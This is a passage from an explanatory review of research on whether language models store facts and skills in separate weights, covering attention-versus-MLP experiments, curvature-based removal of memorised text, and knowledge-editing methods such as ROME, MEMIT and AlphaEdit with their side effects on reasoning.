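The attention weights were better at learning the new search, and the MLP weights were better at memorising. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation. Like Knowlton's comparison of amnesic and Parkinson's patients, it concerns learning. It doesn't show what the model loses when a part is damaged. The difference is also one of degree, since every group of weights could learn both tasks and the full MLP was less than one point behind attention on the search.

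The second column of results is more surprising, because changing only the value and output weights in attention made the model lose four-fifths of its old sequences, more than changing the MLP did. If the sequences were stored only in the MLP weights, changing attention weights should have done little harm. That was partly true of the query and key weights, although the model learned the new search equally well with either attention group. The pattern was similar in a repeat of the experiment with a much lighter memory load, so it wasn't just a result of filling the model to capacity.

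### Storage and access

The measure in bits can't show whether a model has lost stored information or only access to it, so Peng and colleagues devised a further test. They took a trained model, replaced one group of weights with random numbers, and retrained the whole model to see how quickly an ability returned. If most of the ability is stored outside those weights, a little retraining should restore it.

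The network recovered breadth-first search fastest after its MLP was reset, more slowly after its value and output weights were reset, and more slowly still after its query and key weights were reset. Recovery took longest after all the attention weights were reset. This fits the view that attention mainly carries out the procedure.

For the memorised sequences, they ran a relearning test, retraining the model on a tenth of the sequences and testing it on the rest. The sequences were random, so any that came back without retraining must have survived in the weights that weren't reset. With a light memory load, 42 per cent of the remaining material returned after they reset the query and key weights, and 35 per cent after they reset the value and output weights. None returned after they reset the MLP. So the MLP held the sequences, and the attention weights helped the model retrieve them.

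The division was less clean when the model had to store more. When the material nearly filled the MLP, only 3 to 5 per cent of it returned after a reset of either attention group, presumably because access to a larger memory is harder to rebuild. When there was more material than the MLP could hold, at most 0.3 per cent survived an MLP reset, which suggests that the attention weights had stored some of it.

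The difference between storing a memory and accessing it explains why changing the value and output weights did so much damage, and another experiment supports this. Peng and colleagues repeated the depth-first search training, but mixed in 1 per cent of the old random sequences. With these reminders, the model kept 76 per cent of its old memory when only the value and output weights changed, compared with 19 per cent without them. It kept 80 per cent when only the query and key weights changed, and 56 per cent when only the MLP changed. The reminders can't have taught the model the other 99 per cent of the sequences. But they may have prevented damage rather than repaired it, so this experiment is less direct evidence than the reset test.

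A method for removing facts that mainly disturbed the value and output weights could make a model fail a closed-book test while the MLP still held the answers. A little further training might then let the model recall them.

### Learning facts can destroy a skill

Peng and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the model new random sequences and then testing its old skill, breadth-first search. The model no longer completed any search correctly, regardless of which weights they let change.

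Even then, the model could retain some of the skill. When the researchers supplied the correct steps so far and asked only for the next token, it got about 60 per cent right if only part of the MLP had changed, and 49 per cent if all of it had. It got 23 per cent right after changes to the query and key weights, and almost none after changes to the value and output weights. Errors compound over a long procedure. If they are independent, a model that gets 60 per cent of tokens right has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting even ten in a row right.

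The skill was more fragile than the facts in one respect, because a model that makes an error every few steps can't finish a search, while a model that has lost half its facts can still answer half the questions. An experimenter who reports only complete answers could therefore conclude that a skill is lost when much of it remains.

### The same test on a pretrained model

Random sequences are a poor substitute for real-world facts, which are connected to each other and appear in many wordings. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the work with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model from Alibaba. The skills were predicting a short program's output, turning a conversation into a correctly formatted request to another program, and answering questions from a passage even when it contradicts what the model has learned. The facts came from three sets of trivia questions.

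| Per cent | Query and key weights | Value and output weights | MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program outputs predicted correctly | 29.4 | 29.2 | 21.1 |
| Requests formatted correctly | 55.6 | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| Answers that followed the passage | 91.7 | 94.5 | 80.7 |
| Old facts kept after learning to predict outputs | 67.2 | 33.0 | 6.8 |
| New facts learned | 1.0 | 30.0 | 92.2 |

Again, the attention weights learned skills better and the MLP weights learned facts better, this time with a very large gap for facts. Training only the query and key weights to predict program outputs preserved two-thirds of the old facts, while training all the weights preserved less than 5 per cent.

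Two results differed from those in the small model. First, changing the MLP now caused the model to lose more old facts than changing the value and output weights did. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks draw on some factual knowledge, which helps keep old facts accessible but can't restore those overwritten in the MLP. They didn't test this directly. Second, learning new facts through the MLP no longer wiped out the old skills. The model kept most of its ability to predict outputs and format requests, though it got worse at following a passage, perhaps because the new facts competed with the information in the passage.

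The loss of old facts should be interpreted with some caution. Qwen2.5-0.5B could answer few of the questions to begin with (535 of 11,313 in one of the three sets). The researchers counted a fact as lost if the model failed a plain closed-book question, and they did no relearning test on this model, so some may only have become harder to retrieve.

### Evidence from other networks

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found the same division of labour by a different method in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers on random strings of 100 ones and zeros, then trained them on a new set until they had forgotten the first. In models with a single attention layer, they restored the old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights. Without retraining, these models recalled the first set better than chance. The old MLP weights therefore held some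 information about the first set, which attention weights trained on other strings could partly use.

Their models also got better at memorising. After the switch, they learned the new strings much faster than they had learned the first ones, although the two sets had nothing in common. To see where this skill lay, the researchers froze the attention weights at different points in training and let only the MLP learn new strings. The MLP learned them better when the attention weights came from later in training. The models had acquired a general skill of memorising, stored partly in their attention weights, that didn't depend on any of the strings they had memorised.

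*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found that training a transformer first on procedural material made it better at predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Copying only the attention weights from this first stage into another network kept most of the benefit, while copying only the MLP weights generally did not.

The layers that contribute most to factual recall seem to differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that these were mainly early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models. Early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models, though one of the tests didn't confirm the Qwen result. A layer can be essential for recalling a fact without storing it, so attention in Qwen models may provide access to facts that the MLP holds. That would explain the apparent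 conflict with the finding that a Qwen model learned new facts mostly through its MLP.

A fact also doesn't have to be stored in a single layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two models with about 8 billion weights each prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find which layers a model needed for the right answer, they let some layers process the name normally and fed the others data about a different person. The model usually needed several layers, often with unneeded ones between them. For most facts, they also found a second set of layers that was enough. Facts could therefore be separate from skills and still be hard to remove, because a model that can no longer retrieve a fact through one set of layers may still retrieve it through another.

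In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tested for a double dissociation between the two abilities. They identified the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were most active in recalling facts and those most active in reasoning, such as working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from examples. Disabling the recall parts lowered factual accuracy by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14 per cent and recall by 3 per cent. This is the right kind of test, but they used only 30 questions of each type, so each main effect amounts to four or five answers. Their account of where reasoning takes place is also inconsistent, because they describe it as concentrated in later layers, yet two of the three layers they list as consistently specialised for it are among the first.

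### Directions in the weights and in the activations

Facts and skills could also be separate even if they are stored in the same weights, because training on facts and training on a skill might change those weights in unrelated ways.

In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the changes that two kinds of training made to Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model on documents to teach it new facts. To teach it to use those facts, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The cosine similarity between the two changes was about −0.002, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Two rounds of fact training on different documents had a similarity of 0.031, and two rounds of reinforcement learning had a similarity of 0.026. These figures are also small, but they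 are more than ten times the size of the figure for the two different kinds of training.

The researchers then tried to copy the skill learned through reinforcement learning. They subtracted the model's weights before this training from its weights afterwards, and added the difference to a model that had only studied a new set of documents. Its closed-book accuracy on those documents rose from 39.7 to 56.9 per cent. In another test, they taught a model to use software tools related to films and added the resulting change in weights to models that had studied the documentation of other tools. The average success rate rose from 21.9 to 32.2 per cent, with gains in all 20 categories. The skill therefore also worked with facts other than those the model had practised it on.

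The similarity figures are weaker evidence. Tang and colleagues taught facts by fine-tuning and skills by reinforcement learning, so the right angle between the changes may reflect the difference between those methods rather than between facts and skills. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching both through ordinary next-token prediction. Changes at right angles can also interfere with each other and, as with breadth-first search, later training on facts could spoil a skill. When Tang and colleagues gave a model the skill first and then fine-tuned it on new documents, it scored 30.3 per cent, slightly worse than a model that had never learned the skill. Adding the skill after the documents gave 44.6 per cent.

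Other researchers have looked for the distinction in a model's activations, the vectors that pass from block to block as it processes a question. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged these vectors separately over questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for recall, then subtracted the recall average from the reasoning average. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question in four families of models, across several subjects and languages.

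Pushing the activations along this direction also raised Gemma2-9B's score on the reasoning questions of a broad academic test from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent. Pushing the other way improved performance on recall questions. Many of the gains were only a point or two, and the researchers chose the strength of the push separately for each kind of question.

Hong and colleagues found that questions fall on a continuous scale rather than into two groups. They had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needed, and the ratings rose steadily along the direction, with a correlation of 0.84 in one model and 0.75 in another. Coding problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. The direction shows that a model processes recall and reasoning questions differently, but the same weights could do both kinds of processing, so it doesn't show that the model stores facts and skills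 in different weights.

Recall can involve reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about factual questions, it often listed related facts before it reached the answer. Given just a list of these facts, the model recalled more answers, even with its reasoning switched off. Some facts are therefore stored in the weights but not recalled in response to a direct question, and a model that can reach them by reasoning will seem to store more facts than one that can't.

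## Can memorised material be cut from the weights without harming reasoning?

Peng and colleagues compared whole groups of weights, such as the MLP and attention weights, and found only a partial division between facts and skills. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a division inside individual MLP matrices. They split each matrix into directions, where a direction is a set of changes to many weights in fixed proportions. Then they deleted the directions that mattered least to the model's predictions, averaged over a large sample of text. The edited model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorised. It did about as well as before on tests of logic but got worse at arithmetic, which is also a skill.

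### Sharp and flat directions

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when the model is certain and right, and it grows as *p* shrinks. Suppose someone moves the weights of a trained model a small distance *s* along some direction. Training has left the model near a low point, where the loss has almost no slope, so what matters is how sharply the loss bends upwards:

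increase in loss ≈ ½ *c* *s*².

The number *c* is the curvature in that direction. A slight change to the weights along it ruins the predictions when *c* is high, but makes almost no difference when *c* is close to zero, meaning the direction is flat.

Earlier studies linked memorisation to high curvature in the loss. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used the curvature of the loss around a training image to measure how strongly a network had memorised it. They varied the image rather than the weights, but the reasoning is similar for weights. A model that recites a passage exactly needs precise values for certain weights, and even a small change to them breaks the recitation.

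Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, which reverses this pattern. In an invented example with 10,000 texts, one direction helps the model with grammar, which every text depends on, so it has a curvature of 2 on each. Another direction matters only for reciting one memorised poem, and has a curvature of 500 on that poem and zero on the other texts. The average curvature is still 2 for the grammar direction, but only 500/10,000 = 0.05 for the poem's direction. Other memorised passages mostly have different sharp directions, so those directions also look flat on average.

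### Finding and deleting the flat directions

Nobody can compute all these curvatures exactly for a large model. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix contains 16 million weights, and a table of how each pair of weights jointly affects the loss would have 256 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces that table with two tables of 16 million entries each in this example.

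To fill in the two tables, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each position, an MLP matrix *W* receives an activation vector **a**. The researchers also calculated a gradient **g**, which shows how changing each number in the matrix's output would change the loss. The tables are averages over all positions:

*A* = average of **a** **a**ᵀ,  *G* = average of **g** **g**ᵀ.

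Each table has eigenvectors, the independent patterns that make it up, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures its strength. An eigenvector **v**ⱼ of *A* is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue μⱼ is large if the pattern is common and strong in the sample. An eigenvector **u**ᵢ of *G* is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is large if the loss is sensitive to it. The matrix *W* is then a sum of parts, each of which responds to one input pattern by producing one output pattern. The size of each part is

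*C*ᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀ *W* **v**ⱼ,

and its curvature mass is the product λᵢμⱼ.

The researchers ranked the parts by curvature mass, kept the highest-ranked ones until they reached a chosen share of the total mass, and set *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. If the output eigenvalues are 8 and 2 and the input eigenvalues are 5 and 1, the four parts have masses of 40, 10, 8 and 2. Keeping 60 per cent of the total requires a mass of at least 36, so only the first part is kept. The ranking ignores the size of *C*ᵢⱼ, so a part with a large *C*ᵢⱼ is removed if the model makes little use of it on the sampled text.

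They applied the 60 per cent threshold to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The procedure needs no list of passages to forget, but they used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

### What the edited model kept

The researchers tested recitation on passages the model had memorised, meaning that when given 64 tokens it produced the next 48 exactly. After the edit, it could still do this for 3.4 per cent of those passages and for 16.1 per cent of a set of historical quotations that the researchers had not used to choose the settings. After BalancedSubnet, a method that trains a model to lose a given list of passages, the model could still recite 6 per cent of passages like those on the list, but 60 per cent of the quotations.

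The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose 20 per cent, from 19.04 to 22.84. The effect on particular abilities varied widely.

| Kind of test | Share of original score kept, % | Example, % correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 | Boolean expressions: 76.4, 81.2 |
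| Open-book questions | 93–99 | Trivia with an encyclopedia page: 76.0, 72.0 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86 | Trivia alone: 78.0, 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 | School word problems: 67.5, 44.7 |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16 | Memorised passages: 99.9, 3.4 |

The model's trivia score fell by 13 points on closed-book questions and by 4 on open-book ones. Someone removing facts would want this pattern, but the effect was weak, since the model could still recall most of the answers.

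The logic scores are encouraging, but some mean little because the original model was already guessing and had no ability to lose. It scored 20.4 per cent at tracking five shuffled objects, where guessing would score 20. Other tests were more informative. For example, when the model had to work out from a chain of statements whether someone was telling the truth, it scored 82.4 per cent before the edit and 82.8 after.

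The 106 per cent figure comes from Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not". The gain was 12 questions out of 250. Merullo and colleagues give an example that only the edited model got right, but the model grouped the terms wrongly and then mistakenly evaluated "false or not true" as true. It reached the right answer only because its last step joined this result to "false" with "and", which always gives "false". The edit therefore seems to have preserved the model's logic, but there is little sign of improvement.

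### Arithmetic and rare facts

The edit harmed mathematical performance largely by causing arithmetic errors. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote identical steps, finding 80 sheep in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse, then setting up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited model answered 220.

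The test scores are consistent with the single example, which is weak evidence on its own. Accuracy on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, and on counting objects from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. In a broad academic test, the score for mathematics fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while computer science stayed at about 26 per cent.

Some facts also survived much better than others. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact and ordered them by how often the two names in each fact appear together in training text. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by a few points. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds, fell by 78 per cent of its original value. The ordering is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

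The edit thus damaged a skill and spared many facts. It did not separate facts from skills, but narrow directions in the weights, which few inputs use, from shared ones, which many inputs use. Either a fact or a skill may use shared directions if thousands of documents rely on it, and narrow ones if few do. The patient IH, who could still calculate after losing most of his knowledge of words and objects, had almost the opposite pattern.

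### Did the model memorise its sums?

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, compares this to people's reliance on multiplication tables. Alternatively, the model may calculate the answers, but with precise machinery that it uses for little else.

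The result is less of a problem for anyone hoping to separate facts from skills if the model memorised its sums than if it calculates them. If it memorised them, the edit removed facts such as "seven and five make twelve", and the model kept its procedure for solving word problems but lost the sums that the procedure needs. If it calculates them, the edit damaged a procedure.

Studies have found real calculation in other models. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research in which several models added every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number as a combination of repeating patterns, such as one with a period of 10 for the last digit and one with a period of 2 for whether the number is odd or even.

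Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers. The model represents a number as positions on several circles, which record its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the model adds 6 and 8, one layer adds the remainders on each circle separately. The results include 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10, and all the circles together identify the sum as 14.

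The model uses the same mechanism for months and days of the week. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the paper behind Goodfire's account. When the researchers altered the mechanism's output, the model named a different month, though they had to raise the signal to many times its normal strength.

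A table of memorised sums alone would not explain this reuse. But OLMo may add differently from Llama, and a model could also combine real calculation with some memorised sums. One could test the edited model by checking which sums it gets wrong. If it had memorised them, it should have lost the rare ones and kept the common ones, as it did with facts. If the edit damaged a mechanism for calculating, the errors should be spread across common and rare sums alike. Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic problems activate the flat directions unusually strongly, but both explanations predict this.

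The text used to measure curvature may also have contributed. K-FAC estimates how much the model's predictions on that text depend on each direction in the weights, and most text contains no sums. Even a mechanism that handled every sum correctly could therefore show low curvature. If so, measuring curvature on text full of arithmetic should protect it.

### Earlier cuts that improved recall

In an earlier study, deleting parts of a weight matrix improved a model's recall of rare facts. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) used singular value decomposition (SVD), which also splits a matrix into parts, and ranks them by their size in the weights without using any text. Deleting the smaller parts of an MLP matrix in a single layer of GPT-J raised its accuracy on a set of facts from 13.3 to 24.1 per cent with no further training. Most of the gains were on facts that are rare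 in the training data, the kind that was harmed most in OLMo.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) helps explain how deletion can improve recall. Given "Madrid is located in", the model Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 50 per cent and "Spain" only 8 per cent. After a similar cut, "the" fell to 3 per cent and "Spain" rose to 30 per cent. The MLP layers had learned that "the" often follows "in", and this association outweighed the fact.

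Chen and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to copy a token from earlier in its input, but replaced the correct answer with a meaningless token half the time. The second MLP learned to produce the meaningless token, while attention found the correct one. When they removed that MLP, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 98 per cent.

The results for rare facts don't necessarily conflict. Sharma and colleagues searched for the layer and amount of deletion that most improved each test, while Merullo and colleagues searched for settings that stopped recitation. A cut can help a weakly stored fact by removing competing information, or destroy it by removing the directions that store it. GPT-J's weights already stored the facts, and the deletion improved access to them.

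Merullo and colleagues also tried SVD on OLMo-2 7B, and it suppressed recitation almost as well as K-FAC. The model still recited 3.0 per cent of the passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations, and its perplexity was slightly lower than after K-FAC, at 22.49. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-weight version of the model, which still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotations after K-FAC and 39.6 per cent after SVD.

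### Follow-up studies in 2026

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. They then kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer. The classifier was nearly as accurate as before on photographs, but it gave fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images their training labels. No cut to the last layer removed the memorised labels while preserving accuracy on photographs.

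They also trained a small transformer to work out a hidden rule from examples in its input. It first learned to handle new rules, then lost some of this ability as it memorised the rules in its training data. Deleting flat directions from an MLP layer restored roughly half of the lost ability and made the model worse on the memorised rules. The same cut in an attention layer only did harm, which fits the evidence that memories lie mainly in the MLP.

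One of their findings that bears on the loss of arithmetic is that the result depended on the data used to measure the curvature. When 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, measuring the curvature on correctly labelled images separated the real task from the memorised errors. Measuring it on all the training images mostly failed to separate them across the network as a whole. Removing memorised material cleanly may therefore require some knowledge of what the model should keep.

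Second, a cut can remove useful features along with noise. Bernstein and colleagues analysed a simple linear model with *d* noise features, each with a variance of 1. A useful feature becomes indistinguishable from the noise if its variance is below

1 + √(*d*/(*n* − *r*)),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *r* the number of useful features. With 100 noise features and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5, so the cut would discard a useful feature with a variance of 1.2. A skill that the sampled text rarely needs could disappear for a similar reason.

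Bernstein and colleagues see their results as support for "intelligent yet ignorant" models, but warn that the separation may differ in larger networks or when the memorised material has meaning. Random noise is an easy case because the network's other abilities don't depend on it.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how Pythia language models memorise both repeated and rare passages. They could remove the memorisation by changing a small set of influential weights. The lower layers were the most involved, whereas Merullo and colleagues got their best results from later layers in OLMo. The best place to cut may therefore depend on the model or the method.

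Curvature is less useful for removing a particular item. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied image generators and measured curvature with respect to the images rather than the weights. Average curvature rose as a generator began to copy its training images, but the curvature of a single image didn't predict how often the generator would copy it. Bernstein and colleagues note that keeping only the sharpest directions doesn't let anyone choose which training examples a network forgets. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training would bring back some of the passages they suppressed.

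Other researchers keep the flat directions and use them to make targeted changes. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to steer edits of chosen facts into directions that matter little to the model's other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines further training to such directions, whether to add knowledge or remove it. In tests on mathematics, programming and unlearning, models trained with CurvDelta kept more of their existing abilities for a given amount of learning or forgetting than models trained with the comparison methods.

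## What does editing facts do to a model's abilities?

Unlike the deletion of flat directions, knowledge editing changes chosen facts in a trained model by altering its weights directly. An edit usually replaces a fact instead of removing it. For example, an edited model might place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Editing is still a useful test of whether facts and skills are separate. If they were fully separate, an editor could change thousands of facts, and the model would reason as well as before and use the new facts wherever they applied.

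### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many later editing methods build on. They first used a procedure called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every activation. Then they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one of the original activations. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries information the model needs to produce the answer.

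Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

ROME therefore edits a middle MLP layer, which Meng and colleagues also view as a lookup table. They treat the layer's whole list of match strengths as a single key, **k**. The layer's second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, *W* **k**. To change a fact, the editor needs the subject's key and a new value **v** that makes the model give the new answer. ROME gets the key by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name. It finds the value by gradual adjustment, with a penalty for changing how the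 model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. It then changes the matrix:

new *W* = *W* + **Λ** (*C*⁻¹ **k**)ᵀ, where **Λ** = (**v** − *W* **k**) / (**k**ᵀ *C*⁻¹ **k**).

The table *C* records how strongly ordinary text uses each part of the key. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

For example, suppose the key has two numbers and the value has one, which measures how strongly the layer favours "Paris". If *W* is (2, 1) and the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), the value is 2 + 1 = 3, and the editor wants 8. Ordinary text uses the first number in the key more than the second, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹ **k** is (0.25, 1), **k**ᵀ *C*⁻¹ **k** is 1.25, and **Λ** is 5/1.25 = 4. The change is (1, 4), so the new weights are (3, 5), and the Space Needle's value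 is 8. Another subject, with the key (1, 0), now gets 3 instead of 2. Adding 2.5 to both weights would also have given the Space Needle 8, but would have raised the other subject's value to 4.5. The formula limits the damage by putting most of the change in the weight that ordinary text uses less.

In tests of 2,000 false facts on GPT-J, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 99.9 per cent of the time, and 99.1 per cent when researchers reworded the prompt. For facts about similar subjects, which should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent before editing. A measure of fluency, which drops when a model repeats itself, hardly changed. Fine-tuning a single layer installed the new answers equally well, but the score for similar subjects fell to 10.3 per cent.

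A single edit does little visible harm. It also changes less than a person would expect, because it works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark.

### Facts that follow from the edited one

When an edit changes a player's team, facts that depend on the team should also change, but the player's nationality should not. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named the consequences of an edit ripple effects and introduced a test of them, RippleEdits. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this test to compare five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so, and 65 per cent of the facts that should have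 stayed the same went from right to wrong.

ROME's results were close to these averages and far worse than its original scores for similar subjects, probably because RippleEdits also tests other facts about the edited subject, which share the subject's key. But the measured damage varies by test. In *SUIT* (2025), the newer editor AlphaEdit scored 100 per cent on one test of facts that should stay the same and 60 per cent on another. It scored only 21 per cent on the logical consequences of an edit.

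Edited models do especially badly on questions that require combining the new fact with another one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to insert false facts into GPT-J, such as that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building. The model should then say that the world's tallest building is in France. With the edit in layer 5, it gave the new fact 92.5 per cent of the time and the second fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's country, 90.8 per cent of the time. If those errors were independent, it would get both facts right in about 84 per cent of cases, but it answered only 28.3 per cent of the two-step questions correctly.

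The depth of the edit matters because a two-step question requires the model to identify a building before its country. Edits to the first fact worked better in early layers, while edits to the second, such as moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain, worked better in late ones, though their accuracy never exceeded 10 per cent in any single layer. Writing each fact into six layers at once raised accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent, averaged over both kinds of edit. But the model's score for leaving facts about similar subjects unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and the fluency of its writing fell by more than half.

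The best method in the original RippleEdits study stated the new fact in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The models could work out many consequences of a fact they had just read, so their failures after weight editing don't come only from an inability to reason.

### Does it matter where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, editing worked best at the layers causal tracing identified. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this held for individual facts, using 652 facts in GPT-J. They edited each fact at several layers and compared the edits' success with the tracing results for those layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. They also tried erasing facts by making the true answer less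 probable. The tracing results added little there too, and at most 3.2 percentage points across all their methods and types of edit.

An edit in one layer may be able to override information that the model has gathered in others. Edits made with ROME in GPT-J had an average success score above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last.

Later studies mostly support them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) reports that editing one well-chosen layer for every fact works nearly as well as finding the best layer for each. Even in one of the weakest cases, biographies in Gemma 3 12B, the single layer scored 85 per cent, compared with 93 for each fact's best layer and 68 for the layer chosen by causal tracing. Tracing also gives inconsistent results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording of the prompt,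 layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third.

Average tracing results remain a rough guide to where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Tracing and editing both favoured the early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name, though the two ranges didn't match exactly.

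Most of these studies count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer, which it can do without losing the old one. The location of the edit may matter more for erasing the old answer than for producing the new one. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared edits to the mechanism that looks up a fact with edits to parts of the model chosen by tracing their effects on the output. Other prompts were less likely to bring back the old answers after edits to the lookup mechanism. When retrained on half of the old answers, models with these edits also recovered the other half more slowly than models with the other edits, or not at all.

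### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT (2023) can write thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) adds protection for existing knowledge. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit allows only changes in the null space of the keys being preserved, meaning changes that leave those keys' values exactly as they were. If (1, 0) is such a key in the invented example, the first weight must stay at 2, so the editor has to add 5 to the second. The Space Needle's value is again 2 + 6 = 8, and the other subject's value stays at 2. In a real model, AlphaEdit estimates the null space from a sample of keys, so edits still cause some damage, which accumulates.

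Many edits in a row can ruin a model. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit lost both the edited facts and general language ability after 2,000 successive edits. A model still worked after 10,000 edits in a single batch, so the number of new facts can't have been the main problem. The paper also introduces a way to edit in sequence that gives exactly the same model at every step as one large batch would.

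The usual checks can miss damage to a model's abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the five fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Those three still gave the new answer to every edited question, and the standard test of unrelated facts showed nothing wrong.

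A model can lose some skill without its MMLU score changing. The gentlest method, a light form of fine-tuning, left the score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. Anand then measured how strongly the model favoured an answer it remembered over a different answer in a passage supplied with the question. Across unedited facts, this preference varied 36 per cent less than before. Anand concludes that the model had become worse at deciding which passages to believe. MMLU also can't show whether editing harms coding. A single wrong step can break a program or a graph search, so coding could suffer before a multiple-choice score does.

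Newer methods prevent much of the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to repeated edits that disturb the largest components of a weight matrix, as ranked by SVD. General abilities depend heavily on these components. The paper's method, REVIVE, protects them and preserved much of the models' general ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

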